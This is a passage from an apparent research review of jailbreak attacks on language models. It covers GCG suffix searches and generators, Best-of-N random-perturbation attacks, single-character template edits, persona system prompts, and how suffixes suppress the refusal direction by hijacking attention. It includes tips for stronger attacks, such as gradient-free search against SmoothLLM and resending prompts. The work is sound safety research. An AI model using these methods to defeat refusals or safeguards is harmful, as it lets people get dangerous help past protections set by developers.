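GCG normally returns one suffix and discards the other candidates, but Liao and Sun kept them all. On 30 requests to the smaller Llama 2 model, the suffix with the lowest loss worked for 20% of them, while at least one candidate worked for 77%. The requests in that 77% had an average of about 12,000 different working suffixes. On Vicuna, the average was about 46,000.

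Most of these suffixes are probably near-duplicates, since every candidate differs from the search's current suffix by one token. Their totals are therefore a rough guide to how common working suffixes are near the ones a search visits. With 256 candidates per step, the Llama 2 searches tried about 256,000 candidates per request and the shorter Vicuna searches about 128,000. Roughly 5% of candidates worked on Llama 2 and 36% on Vicuna, even counting those tried before the search had found any that worked.

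The Vicuna figure could be this high even if a random token replacement usually breaks a GCG prompt, because GCG uses gradients to find promising replacements. The region of successful prompts may be narrow in most directions but wide in those the gradient favours.

The 5% figure for Llama 2 is less certain. One of the two automatic judges reportedly agreed with people 95% of the time, so its errors could account for some of that figure, although a response also had to pass a keyword check.

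Liao and Sun then trained a language model, also called AmpleGCG, to write suffixes like the ones they had collected. They tested it on 100 other requests, including 56 on which every GCG candidate had failed against Llama 2. With 200 suffixes per request, AmpleGCG succeeded on 99% of them, and about 11 different suffixes worked for each request. None of its suffixes matched any GCG had produced, and they varied much more than the candidates from a single GCG search. A failed GCG search is therefore weak evidence that no working suffix exists.

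Rajput and Subramanyam (2026), in *SALSA*, trained a much smaller generator on 1,686 GCG suffixes and tested it on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. A single sampled suffix worked for 5% of requests, but with 100 suffixes per request, at least one worked for 96%. The last column below shows the results we would expect if every suffix had an independent 5% chance of working on every request.

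| Suffixes tried per request | Measured success | Expected from independent 5% chances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 15 | 48% | 54% |
| 25 | 73% | 72% |
| 50 | 84% | 92% |
| 100 | 96% | 99% |

The match is fairly close. Rajput and Subramanyam point out that a small sample would have done much better if the generator had learned a few very effective suffixes. It seems to have learned many weak ones instead. The shortfall at 50 and 100 probably means some requests are harder than others.

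With 100 tries per request, the judge also has 100 chances to make a mistake, so some of these successes may be false positives. Trying 100 random strings per request would show how much of the 96% depends on what the generator learned.

Simple counting shows how regions of working suffixes can be tiny and still very numerous. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about $10^{90}$ different suffixes of 20 tokens. Suppose that a suffix keeps working after any two token replacements, which would make it sturdier than most. The region around it then contains about

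$$\binom{20}{2}\times 32{,}000^2\approx 2\times10^{11}$$

suffixes. Even if there were $10^{60}$ separate regions of this size, a random string would have less than a one-in-a-billion-billion chance of landing in one. A few random changes would take you out of any of these regions, and random guessing would almost never take you into one, but a guided search would have an enormous number of targets.

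### Spare tokens and ordinary features

A suffix with many spare tokens should survive some damage. In *Mask-GCG*, Mu, Ying and colleagues (2025) looked for spare tokens by learning a weight for each position in the suffix during the search. They removed tokens with low weights and restored them if the loss got worse. On average, they could remove only 4.1% of the tokens in 20-token suffixes, or less than one per suffix, and 7.5% in 30-token suffixes, or about two. Success rates stayed about the same. In one unusual case, they cut a 30-token suffix to 18 tokens.

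So most suffixes have few redundant tokens, which fits their fragility. The experiment may even overstate the redundancy, because the search could adjust the remaining tokens after each removal, while a finished suffix isn't adjusted. This may help explain why 97% of finished gibberish prompts for Llama 2 stopped working when Cherepanova and Zou removed all the punctuation, even though punctuation tended to get low weights in Mask-GCG.

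Suffixes can also defeat refusal by accident. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing the Unseen*, collected harmless requests and wrote the responses in a fixed style, either as poems or as numbered points. For each style, they then searched for a suffix that would make a model respond in it. On the smaller Llama 2 model, both suffixes produced the intended style for nearly 90% of new harmless requests. When added to harmful requests, the numbered-points suffix succeeded 67.8% of the time and the poem suffix never did. This may be because a model that has to start with a numbered point has less room for the usual opening of a refusal, whereas it can refuse in a poem as easily as in prose.

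The search for the numbered-points suffix used no harmful text, so at least some of the weakness the suffix exposes must be in the model. A jailbreak search may simply find strings that already strongly affect the model's style.

Zhao and colleagues also ran their search on harmful examples and found suffixes with odd side effects. One made the model repeat itself, and another made it write its answers as programs in the old programming language BASIC. Each defeated refusal on about 90% of harmful requests. The different side effects are better evidence of variety than a count of different strings, because suffixes that behave so differently are unlikely to be minor variations on each other.

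### Pockets or broad regions?

Researchers had a similar argument about image classifiers a decade earlier. In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues showed that tiny changes to an image could make a classifier mislabel it. They suggested that these altered images lie close to nearly every ordinary image, in pockets that random sampling almost never finds.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy offered a simpler explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Take a classifier that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If we change every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$, always in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by

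$$\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|$$

With 10,000 pixels, weights of size 0.1 and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the score rises by 10. Changes of the same size in random directions mostly cancel out, and typically move the score by about 0.1. The chosen changes therefore have a hundred times the effect of random ones, without any pockets. Goodfellow and colleagues also found that when they moved an image steadily in the chosen direction, the classifier mislabelled it over a wide, unbroken range. Tramèr and colleagues later estimated, in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), that the mislabelled images near an ordinary one fill a connected space of about 25 dimensions.

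In the simple classifier, random noise moves the score by only 0.1, so an image is fragile only if the attack stopped just past the boundary. If the image instead sits in a small pocket, random noise could easily undo the attack wherever it stopped.

The gap between random and chosen changes also appears in text. Random strings almost never work as jailbreaks, but that would be true whether the fragility belonged to the model or to the search, so it can't settle the question.

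The idea of a tiny step doesn't carry over to text, so a suffix can be fragile simply because the smallest possible edit is large. There is no token halfway between "lantern" and "Tuesday", and replacing one token in a 20-token suffix changes a twentieth of the string. Suppose each token gives the model an equal push towards answering, and 18 of the 20 pushes are enough. The suffix then fails once three tokens are replaced with ones that give no push, even though nothing about the model resembles a pocket.

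We can still define a connected region for text. Two suffixes are neighbours if they differ by one token, and a region is connected if we can get from any suffix in it to any other through neighbours that all work. GCG changes one token at a time, so the working suffixes from a single search may form a long, thin chain. A random replacement would usually leave the chain, but the suffixes at its two ends might have no tokens in common. Finding many different working suffixes therefore doesn't show that they belong to separate regions. We could test whether they do by turning one working suffix into another a token at a time, trying different orders, and checking whether any order keeps the suffix working at every step.

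Working text suffixes may also be scattered points in a large, continuous region of embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model converts tokens into before processing them. Zhao and colleagues searched for embeddings directly, without requiring them to match any real token. Their best suffix made of real tokens succeeded on 77.8% of harmful requests to Llama 2, and their best unrestricted one succeeded on all of them. The higher success rate alone doesn't prove that such a region exists.

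### Searching for sturdier suffixes

If suffixes are fragile only because GCG doesn't optimize for robustness, a search that does should find sturdier ones. Robey and colleagues tried something like this in their adaptive attack on SmoothLLM, but the attack worked no better than ordinary GCG. They couldn't apply GCG directly to the defence because SmoothLLM's random edits and majority vote provide no usable gradient. Averaging the loss over several edited copies of the prompt also failed, because changing characters can change the number of tokens, which gave the copies gradients of different sizes that couldn't be added together.

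They therefore attacked a stand-in that replaced random tokens without changing the number of tokens. They searched for a suffix with a low average loss over many damaged versions, which is close to searching directly for robustness.

This search did no better, which is some evidence that sturdy suffixes are hard to find. But the stand-in differs from the defence, and a suffix that tolerates a replaced token may still fail when a typo splits one token into three. An attacker could also search without gradients by making random replacements in the suffix, running the real defence on each result and keeping whichever suffix gets through most often. This would be slow, since every trial means running the model on many copies of the prompt, but it would avoid the need for a stand-in.

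In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) defeated 12 published defences by adapting their attacks to each one, with success rates above 90% against most of the defences. One failed adaptive attack is therefore weak evidence that working suffixes have to be fragile.

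## How stable is refusal when a request is repeated or barely changed?

Models usually refuse a plainly harmful request each time someone repeats it, though for some requests they refuse or answer at random. Trying enough variations with random typos and capital letters gets many more answers. On some older models, adding a single character in the right place was enough to get an answer.

### Repeating a request

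In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model responded to each request five times at each of four temperatures. The five runs at each temperature differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the software's random choices. A judge model labelled every response a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer.

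Larsen's stability index is the share of responses that have the most common label:

$$\text{stability}=\frac{\max_c n_c}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses and $n_c$ is the number with label $c$. One request for copyrighted text got 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full answers, so its index is 11/20, or 0.55. A request that a model answers in full every time scores the maximum of 1, so the index measures consistency rather than safety.

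A simpler measure is the flip rate, the share of requests for which at least one of the five labels differs from the others.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

A model can flip between refusing and complying even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable token. Rounding differences in the hardware can change which of two almost equally probable tokens is picked, and this changes the rest of the response. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to only 17.6% of the requests.

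The judge caused some of the flips too. For 154 requests, Qwen 2.5's five responses at temperature zero were identical, yet the judge gave nine of these sets mixed labels. So the judge caused at least 9 of that model's 81 flips. The true number is probably much higher, since the judge would produce about 51 flips if it were equally inconsistent on all 876 requests. For Llama 3.1, the judge gave mixed labels to only 1 of 643 sets of identical responses, so by the same calculation it accounts for only one or two of that model's 45 flips.

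Over all 20 runs, 24.9% of requests flipped on average, but many of these flips were between a refusal and a partial answer. If we count partial answers as refusals, the figure is 11.4%.

Most of the unstable requests were about copyright. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and found that 89% of the 112 about copyright had an index below 0.8, compared with 22% of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. That makes about 100 unstable copyright requests, and no model had more than about 125 unstable requests in total. The models' training may well have been unclear about whether to recite a passage from a novel, so much of this instability probably reveals little about how firmly they refuse to help with a weapon.

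In 87% of model-request pairs, none of the 20 responses was a full answer. In the other 13%, the model typically answered about half the time. Asking one of these models again after a refusal would therefore usually have gained nothing, but in a minority of cases a couple more tries would have been enough to get an answer.

Twenty tries are unlikely to reveal an answer that comes up once in a thousand. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to the smaller Llama 2 chat model 100 times each, at a temperature of 0.8, a common default. A keyword judge found at least one success for every request. A stricter judge, which scored how specific and convincing the responses were, found at least one for half of the requests. When the model responded only once to each request, neither judge found any successes.

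Even the stricter figure is uncertain. If that judge scored all 100 responses to each request and wrongly marked just 0.7% of refusals as successes, it would report a success for about half the requests even if the model never gave a harmful answer. Nguyen and colleagues read their result as a sign of "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion". In a sense this is true of every language model, because refusal training makes harmful answers less probable but doesn't remove them. The size of that probability matters more, and measuring it requires more accurate judging than this experiment had.

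### Random changes

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) used better judging and added random changes to the repeated requests. The researchers sent each of 159 harmful requests, excluding those about copyright, up to 10,000 times with different random surface changes, such as typos and odd capitals, and stopped at the first success for each request. They read every response that the judge model had marked as harmful.

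The table shows the share of requests that succeeded within 100 and within 10,000 tries on models current in 2024. It also shows reliability, measured by resending each successful prompt 100 times.

| Model | Success within 100 tries | Success within 10,000 tries | Reliability at temperature 1 | Reliability at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 78% | 46.0% | 51.7% |
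| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 92% | 44.7% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 89% | 24.3% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 95% | 26.4% | 28.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 64% | 15.5% | 23.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 50% | 14.9% | 15.0% |

Changing the requests worked far better than repeating them. When Hughes and colleagues sent each request 500 times unchanged, at temperature 1, they succeeded on roughly 3% to 19% of the requests, depending on the model. With changes, 500 tries succeeded on 24% to 68%.

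Success rose with the number of tries $N$ along a curve close to

$$-\log(\text{ASR})=aN^{-b}$$

We can check this formula on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attack's success rates at 100 and 10,000 tries give $a \approx 3.2$ and $b \approx 0.28$. With these values, the formula predicts a success rate of 62.5% at 1,000 tries, and the measured rate was 62.7%. With this $b$, ten times as many tries roughly halves $-\log(\text{ASR})$, so each additional try adds less, but the success rate keeps rising.

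The rise is slow because some requests are more likely to succeed on each try than others. The easy ones succeed early, and the average rises more slowly once mostly hard ones remain. If every request had the same chance $p$ of succeeding on each try, the share still unanswered after $N$ tries would be $(1-p)^N$, which shrinks very quickly once $N$ is much larger than $1/p$. To account for the differences between requests, *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) draws each request's chance of success from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1.

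A single beta curve does not always fit the results. In the experiments of *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), some requests succeeded on nearly every try, others rarely succeeded, and a large share failed all 100 tries. To fit this pattern, the analysis adds a separate group of requests with no chance of success. Those requests may instead have a very small chance. A request with a one-in-a-thousand chance has a 90% probability of failing 100 times in a row, but would almost certainly succeed at least once in 10,000 tries.

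Biroli (2026) disputes the power law in *Escaping Alignment*, arguing that the exponent $b$ grows slowly with the number of tries. If so, a power law fitted to a short run will underestimate success in a longer one. Hughes and colleagues did see this when they forecast success at 10,000 tries from the first 1,000, but only for the models that ended with high success rates. They blamed their forecasting method, which assumed that any request that hadn't yet succeeded never would. Either explanation could be right, and both give developers reason not to be reassured by a forecast based on a short test.

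### Does a success repeat?

The summaries of reliability in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* don't agree. For text prompts at temperature 1, the main text gives 30% and a table caption gives 32%. The introduction gives about 20%, with no indication of which kinds of input that covers. The six figures in the table average 28.6%, or 30.2% if each model is weighted by the number of requests that succeeded on it, which may explain the 30%. At temperature zero, the caption gives 47%, but the six figures average 32.8% and no obvious weighting produces 47%.

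Taking 30% as the chance that a successful prompt works on any later try, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

$$1-0.7^n$$

If a jailbreak prompt works 30% of the time and each try is independent, the chance that it works at least once is 51% in two tries, 83% in five and 97% in ten. A prompt that usually fails is therefore still quite useful to someone who can resend it.

That calculation assumes every prompt has the same 30% chance. If half of them instead worked 10% of the time and the other half 50%, the average would still be 30%, but the chance of a success in ten tries would fall to about 83%. The assumption fails completely at temperature zero, where most prompts worked either nearly every time or almost never, and resending one that never works does not help.

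Hughes and colleagues conclude from the low reliability that the attack exploits randomness and does not discover patterns that reliably cause harm. They looked for features that the successful changes shared and found none, which supports the claim about patterns. The claim about randomness is ambiguous, because an attacker can be lucky in two ways. The changes may happen to produce a version of the request that the model tends to answer, or the model may give a rare answer to a version that it nearly always refuses.

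Reliability helps to separate the two. Let $p$ be the chance that a particular version works, and let it vary from version to version. A search that keeps the first success is more likely to keep a version with a high $p$, and the average chance that the kept version works again is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[p^2]}{\mathbb{E}[p]}$$

If all versions of a request were equally likely to work, the chance that a successful version works again would be $\mathbb{E}[p]$, the same as for a new version. If every version either always worked or never did, a successful version would work again 100% of the time.

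For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, extending the fitted curve back to a single try suggests that a new version of a request worked about 4% of the time, or 5% if we exclude requests that never succeeded. These estimates are rough because Hughes and colleagues ignored the first few tries when they fitted their curves. But a version that had already worked succeeded again 46% of the time, so the changes mattered a great deal and luck in the response can't be the main explanation.

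The results at temperature zero support the same conclusion. Chance has almost no effect on the response at that setting, yet the attack's success rate fell by only 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus. It fell by 27.7 points on Gemini 1.5 Pro, the largest drop among the text models. The reliability figures at temperature zero also suggest that for about a third of the successful prompts, the random changes had made a harmful answer the model's default response, while the other two thirds had also needed some luck in the response.

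Biroli's model keeps the two kinds of luck apart. With $N$ versions of each request and $M$ responses to each version, the success rate is

$$\text{ASR}(N,M)=\Big\langle 1-\big\langle(1-p)^M\big\rangle_{\text{versions}}^{\,N}\Big\rangle_{\text{requests}}$$

where the angle brackets are averages. Suppose one version in a hundred works half the time and the rest never do. An attacker who can afford 100 responses will succeed 39% of the time by trying 100 versions once each, 31% of the time by trying 50 versions twice, and only 1% of the time by trying one version 100 times.

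For $p$, Biroli borrows a formula from physics in which refusal is a barrier:

$$p=e^{-\alpha-\eta/T}$$

Each request has a fixed barrier $\alpha$, and each version of it adds a random barrier $\eta$ that is easier to cross at a higher temperature $T$. Biroli ran experiments on small open models with up to 100 versions per request, and used the results to fit five numbers that describe how these barriers vary on a given model. The fitted numbers predicted the results for 10,000 versions well. Most of the experiments added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, but a smaller test that changed characters in the prompt gave the same general pattern.

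However, the formula can't be right at very low temperatures. As $T$ approaches zero, the predicted chance of success falls to zero for almost every version, but Hughes and colleagues found that the attack still worked well at that setting. The barrier is better treated as a useful summary of data at ordinary temperatures than as a description of what happens inside a model.

In *Defense Against the Dark Prompts*, Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues (2025) repeated the attack on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and 26,946 of 795,000 changed prompts (3.4%) succeeded. They then asked the same model whether each of 1,000 successful prompts was dangerous or an attempted jailbreak, and it flagged 99.8% of them. The typos evidently didn't stop the model from recognizing almost all of these prompts as suspect when that was its task, even though it had answered them.

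The test was lenient, in that Armstrong and colleagues asked the question 25 times per prompt and blocked the prompt if at least nine answers were "yes". Scrambled text may also look like a jailbreak regardless of what it asks for. The model flagged only 0.4% of 250 harmless prompts, but those had no typos. Scrambling them in the same way would show whether the model was reacting to harmful content or to the scrambling itself.

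### One extra character

Lin, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, found that a much smaller change had a larger effect. Software wraps each user's message in a chat template, fixed text that marks who is speaking. The researchers added one space at the end of the template, where the model's response begins, and sent 100 harmful requests to open models released in 2023 and 2024.

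| Model | Nothing added | Space added |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3% | 100% |
| Llama 7B | 1% | 92% |
| Guanaco 7B | 36% | 100% |
| Falcon 7B | 73% | 84% |
| Mistral 7B | 21% | 58% |
| MPT 7B | 15% | 21% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 22% | 79% |
| Qwen2 72B | 0% | 37% |

The column with nothing added is an essential control. Falcon answered 73% of the requests in that column, so most of its 84% can't be attributed to the addition. A keyword judge produced all these figures, but when the first authors read 80 responses themselves, they reached the same verdict on 74.

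A chatbot user normally can't change the end of the template. Some companies let programmers write the opening of a response, though, and Lin and colleagues used this to test two commercial models. Adding a space had no useful effect on either. The most effective single character they tried raised the success rate from 0% to 33% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 19% to 58% on GPT-3.5.

Their explanation is that the tokeniser usually joins a space to the word after it, so a space rarely appears as its own token in training text. When it does, a number nearly always follows. A model whose response starts with a lone space may therefore begin a numbered list, which would interfere with a refusal much as the numbered-points suffix from Zhao and colleagues seems to.

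There is good evidence that lists help explain the effect in some of the models. With the space added, Guanaco and Mistral began nearly all their responses with a number, and Vicuna began 82% of its responses that way. The original Llama model never did, but its success rate still rose from 1% to 92%, so lists can't be the full explanation.

In the preprint of the same paper, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024) trained two copies of Vicuna on the same 1,000 general examples, but put a space in front of each example for one copy. When they then added a space to the template, that copy complied with 23% of harmful requests and the other with 99%. Training with the space had restored most of the refusals. This may also be why Llama 2 was immune, since it already began every response with a space. But adding other characters still worked on the copy trained with spaces.

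So one character can be a drastic change. A stray space that a person would barely notice strongly affected these models' predictions about what kind of text came next.

### A different system prompt

Text far from the request can also determine whether a jailbreak works. Park and colleagues replayed jailbreaks from three attacks with system prompts that described five ordinary personalities. Of the three attacks, PAIR writes fluent prompts, AutoDAN evolves hand-written ones, and LAA combines a template with a suffix found by search. The table gives the success rate with no personality and the lowest and highest rates among the five personalities. Each rate comes from 50 requests, so one request is worth two percentage points.

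| Model | PAIR | LAA | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4% (0–8) | 2% (10–58) | 16% (16–18) |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% (0–14) | 14% (6–38) | 0% (0–10) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% (4–6) | 88% (72–84) | 0% (0–0) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% (2–12) | 90% (38–86) | 54% (2–58) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8% (12–18) | 92% (90–96) | 86% (76–90) |
| Mistral 7B | 16% (12–26) | 98% (92–100) | 8% (8–20) |
| Vicuna 7B | 36% (26–40) | 96% (94–98) | 82% (82–86) |

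In half of the 18 combinations where some personality helped the attack, the gain was only one or two requests. The best of five tries will often beat a single try by that much by chance. But the rise from 2% to 58% on the smaller Llama 2 model held up on the full set of 520 AdvBench requests, where the same personality, conscientiousness, raised the rate from 1.5% to 54%. Park and colleagues also tried 15 ordinary job descriptions on this model, such as "resume editor", and all of them raised the rate, to between 10% and 86%.

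Yet on two other sets of harmful requests, the same attack on the same model never succeeded, with or without a personality. The keyword judge used in these tests can't explain the difference, because a keyword judge also found the large rise on the original 50 requests. The requests, or the suffixes that the search found for them, must matter.

Wording matters as well as content. On the larger Llama 2 model, Park and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase each personality description ten times. The average success rate rose for all five personalities, though their order stayed the same, with openness highest and agreeableness lowest. The original description of an agreeable person had lowered the success rate from 14% to 6%, but its paraphrases averaged 18%. A single wording is therefore not enough evidence to call even that description protective.

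To see whether these shifts were visible inside the model, the researchers recorded its activations at the last token before it responded and trained a simple classifier to tell successful prompts from failed ones. The classifier defines an axis along which each prompt has a position. This axis is related to but distinct from the refusal direction, which comes from comparing harmful with harmless requests. Given one successful and one failed prompt, the classifier ranked them correctly about 97% of the time. The prompts' average position under each system prompt also had a correlation of 0.94 with the success rate.

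That correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because a classifier trained to separate successes from failures will almost inevitably place a system prompt with more successes further along its axis. Training the classifier on the personalities and applying it to the job descriptions is a fairer test, and the correlation there fell to 0.61. Park and colleagues also didn't move the activations along the axis to see whether the responses changed, so the axis predicts refusal but may not cause it.

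### How near is the boundary?

We can think of a decision boundary as the set of prompts that a model is equally likely to refuse or answer. A small change to a prompt near the boundary changes the outcome, while the same change to a prompt further away has no visible effect. For example, if a change multiplies the odds of an answer by seven, a prompt that succeeds half the time will succeed 87.5% of the time, but one that succeeds once in 10,000 tries will still fail more than 99.9% of the time.

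This fits what Park and colleagues found. Personalities that changed the success rates of some jailbreaks by dozens of points never led to an answer to a plain harmful request. Presumably, the plain requests were too far from the boundary for a change of system prompt to matter, while the jailbreaks brought the prompts much closer to it.

More surprisingly, this seems to be true of jailbreaks that failed. Without a personality description, 49 of the 50 LAA prompts failed on the smaller Llama 2 model. Adding an ordinary description of a conscientious person made more than half of the 50 work. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1, without changing the text, also increased their success rate from 2% to 20%. Many of the 49 must have been near misses. The 2% success rate doesn't show this, because it counts near misses and hopeless attempts alike as failures.

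We learn much more from a jailbreak's fragility about the prompts near it, which a search has already moved towards the boundary between refusal and compliance, than about the plain request where the search began. If changing two characters of a suffix brings back a refusal, the refused prompt is close to the boundary, but it still contains nearly all of the suffix.

A plain request can also be close to the boundary between refusal and compliance for some kinds of change and far from it for others. Vicuna refused almost every plain request until Lin and colleagues added a space, after which it refused none. Trying thousands of random typos is a slow way to find a change that works, but it requires no knowledge of where to look. How close a refusal is to failing therefore depends on which changes are allowed.

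## What happens inside the model when a suffix defeats refusal?

A successful GCG suffix weakens an internal signal that normally leads to refusal. In the small open models that researchers have examined, it seems to do this by dominating the last few tokens before the response, where the model would otherwise pick up information about the harmful request. Some of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers changed a model's internal state and watched the response change. The rest is correlational and shows only what tends to accompany a successful jailbreak.

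### The refusal direction

A model processes a prompt in layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a list of thousands of numbers that we can treat as a point in space. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged a model's activations over 128 harmful requests, did the same for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first:

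$$\mathbf{r}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{x}_i^{\text{harmful}}-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{x}_j^{\text{harmless}}$$

They did this at every layer, for each template token between the end of the user's message and the start of the response. They took the model's refusal direction to be the candidate that gave the most control over refusal with the least effect on other behaviour.

To find how far an activation $\mathbf{x}$ lies along $\mathbf{r}$, we divide $\mathbf{r}$ by its length to get $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, then take the projection $\hat{\mathbf{r}}\cdot\mathbf{x}$. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with a harmful average of (3, 6) and a harmless average of (−1, 3). Then $\mathbf{r}$, the harmful average minus the harmless one, is (4, 3), its length is 5, and $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is (0.8, 0.6).

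| Invented activation | Coordinates | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Average harmful request | (3, 6) | 6 |
| Average harmless request | (−1, 3) | 1 |
| One harmful request | (1, 7) | 5 |
| The same request with a suffix | (2, −1) | 1 |

The suffix lowers the request's projection from 5 to 1, the same as for an average harmless request. But the two requests' points, (2, −1) and (−1, 3), are still five units apart because they differ at right angles to the refusal direction, which the projection doesn't measure. A real model has thousands of dimensions in which such differences can occur.

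Arditi and colleagues intervened in two ways. They added $\mathbf{r}$ to the activations of harmless requests, which in the example moves (−1, 3) to (3, 6). They also removed the direction from harmful requests, an operation known as ablation:

$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}-(\hat{\mathbf{r}}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

This moves (1, 7) to (−3, 4), whose projection onto the direction is zero. On 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, ablating the direction at every layer and token sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests. Adding the direction at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, one Gemma model declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

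So the direction influences refusal, but it is less clear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues note that it could represent something like "harm" or "danger". These interventions also do not show that jailbreaks work by suppressing the direction.

### One suffix on one model

Arditi and colleagues found one adversarial suffix that jailbroke the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen chat model on many requests. They took 128 harmful requests that the model refused and ran each one three times: alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a new random suffix of the same length. Each time, they recorded the last token's activation and its cosine similarity to the refusal direction, which is the projection divided by the activation's length.

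The similarity was high for the plain requests and stayed high with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level of 128 harmless requests.

The random suffixes serve as a control because any suffix makes the prompt longer and puts more text between the request and the response, and either change might have weakened the signal. The control rules out both explanations, as well as the possibility that any nonsense text would have the same effect.

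However, the adversarial suffix, unlike the random ones, defeats refusal. If the refusal direction tracks whether the model is about to refuse, any successful jailbreak should score low on it, regardless of how the jailbreak works. The low score could then be a result of the jailbreak's success rather than its cause. A better test would keep the suffix, restore the lost part of the activation and check whether the model refuses again.

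Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, made 10,000 suffixes for each of four models and found that those that pushed a model more strongly away from the refusal direction succeeded more often on new requests. The Qwen suffix was therefore probably not a fluke, but this result is also mostly correlational. The link is strong enough that *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) ablates the refusal direction as a stand-in for jailbreaks when training models to resist them.

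### Competing for attention

Attention is the only step in which a model moves information from one token to another. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head uses weights to set how much a token takes from the tokens before it. Arditi and colleagues identified the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction on harmful requests. When the adversarial suffix was added, those heads contributed much less, and much of their attention moved from the request to the suffix. This suggests that the last token carries a weak refusal signal because it takes in less of the request.

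Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, tested this explanation with far more suffixes. They used GCG to make 1,200 suffixes for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model and tried them on 741 requests. A suffix's universality is the share of requests on which it works. Although each suffix was made for a single harmful request, most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

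Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked the template tokens just before the response from attending to the suffix at every layer. Nearly every jailbreak failed. This result is less informative than it looks, because the model computes the first token of its response at the last template token, and with attention blocked, the suffix cannot affect that first token.

In a second version of the experiment, the researchers started the response with a phrase that agreed to the request, so the suffix no longer had to produce one. Later response tokens could attend to the suffix directly, but for most suffixes, blocking the template tokens still defeated more than 60% of the jailbreaks. The suffix must therefore pass something besides the opening words through the template tokens.

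They also ran the reverse experiment, pairing 300 failed attacks with successful ones on the same requests. In each pair, they took what attention had delivered to the template tokens in the successful attack and copied it into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then worked, although their prompts hadn't changed. Together, the two interventions show that this route is necessary for many jailbreaks and sufficient for most.

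To measure how far a suffix dominates the route, Ben-Tov and colleagues split the attention output at the last template token into the parts that come from different stretches of the prompt. If the total is $\mathbf{Y}$ and the suffix supplies $\mathbf{Y}_s$, the suffix's dominance is

$$D_s=\frac{\mathbf{Y}_s\cdot\mathbf{Y}}{\lVert\mathbf{Y}\rVert^2}$$

Suppose the total is (3, 4), with (3, 3) from the suffix, (−0.5, 0.5) from the request and (0.5, 0.5) from everything else. The dominance scores are 0.84 for the suffix, 0.02 for the request and 0.14 for everything else, which add up to 1. The request is still in the prompt, but it contributes almost nothing at the point where the response begins.

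GCG suffixes come close to this extreme, and Ben-Tov and colleagues call their dominance hijacking. In one example they plotted, the request's contribution began to fade after about the seventh layer, and the suffix dominated from about the fifteenth. Across 30 requests, GCG suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as any of the comparison texts, which included random characters, ordinary prose, formatting instructions and a hand-written jailbreak.

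### Hijacking and universality

A suffix that works by drowning out the request should work on many requests, because its effect depends little on what the request says. Ben-Tov and colleagues compared hijacking strength with universality for 350 suffixes and found a rank correlation of 0.55 at the layer where the link was strongest. Hijacking strength therefore accounts for about 30% of the variation in the suffixes' universality ranking (0.55 squared). The rest must depend on other things, perhaps including what the suffix puts in the request's place.

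When they measured hijacking only on prompts that the model refused, the suffixes that worked more widely on other prompts still hijacked more strongly. This avoids the problem in the Qwen experiment, where low scores might have reflected success. The result also fits the near misses that Park and colleagues found among failed LAA prompts.

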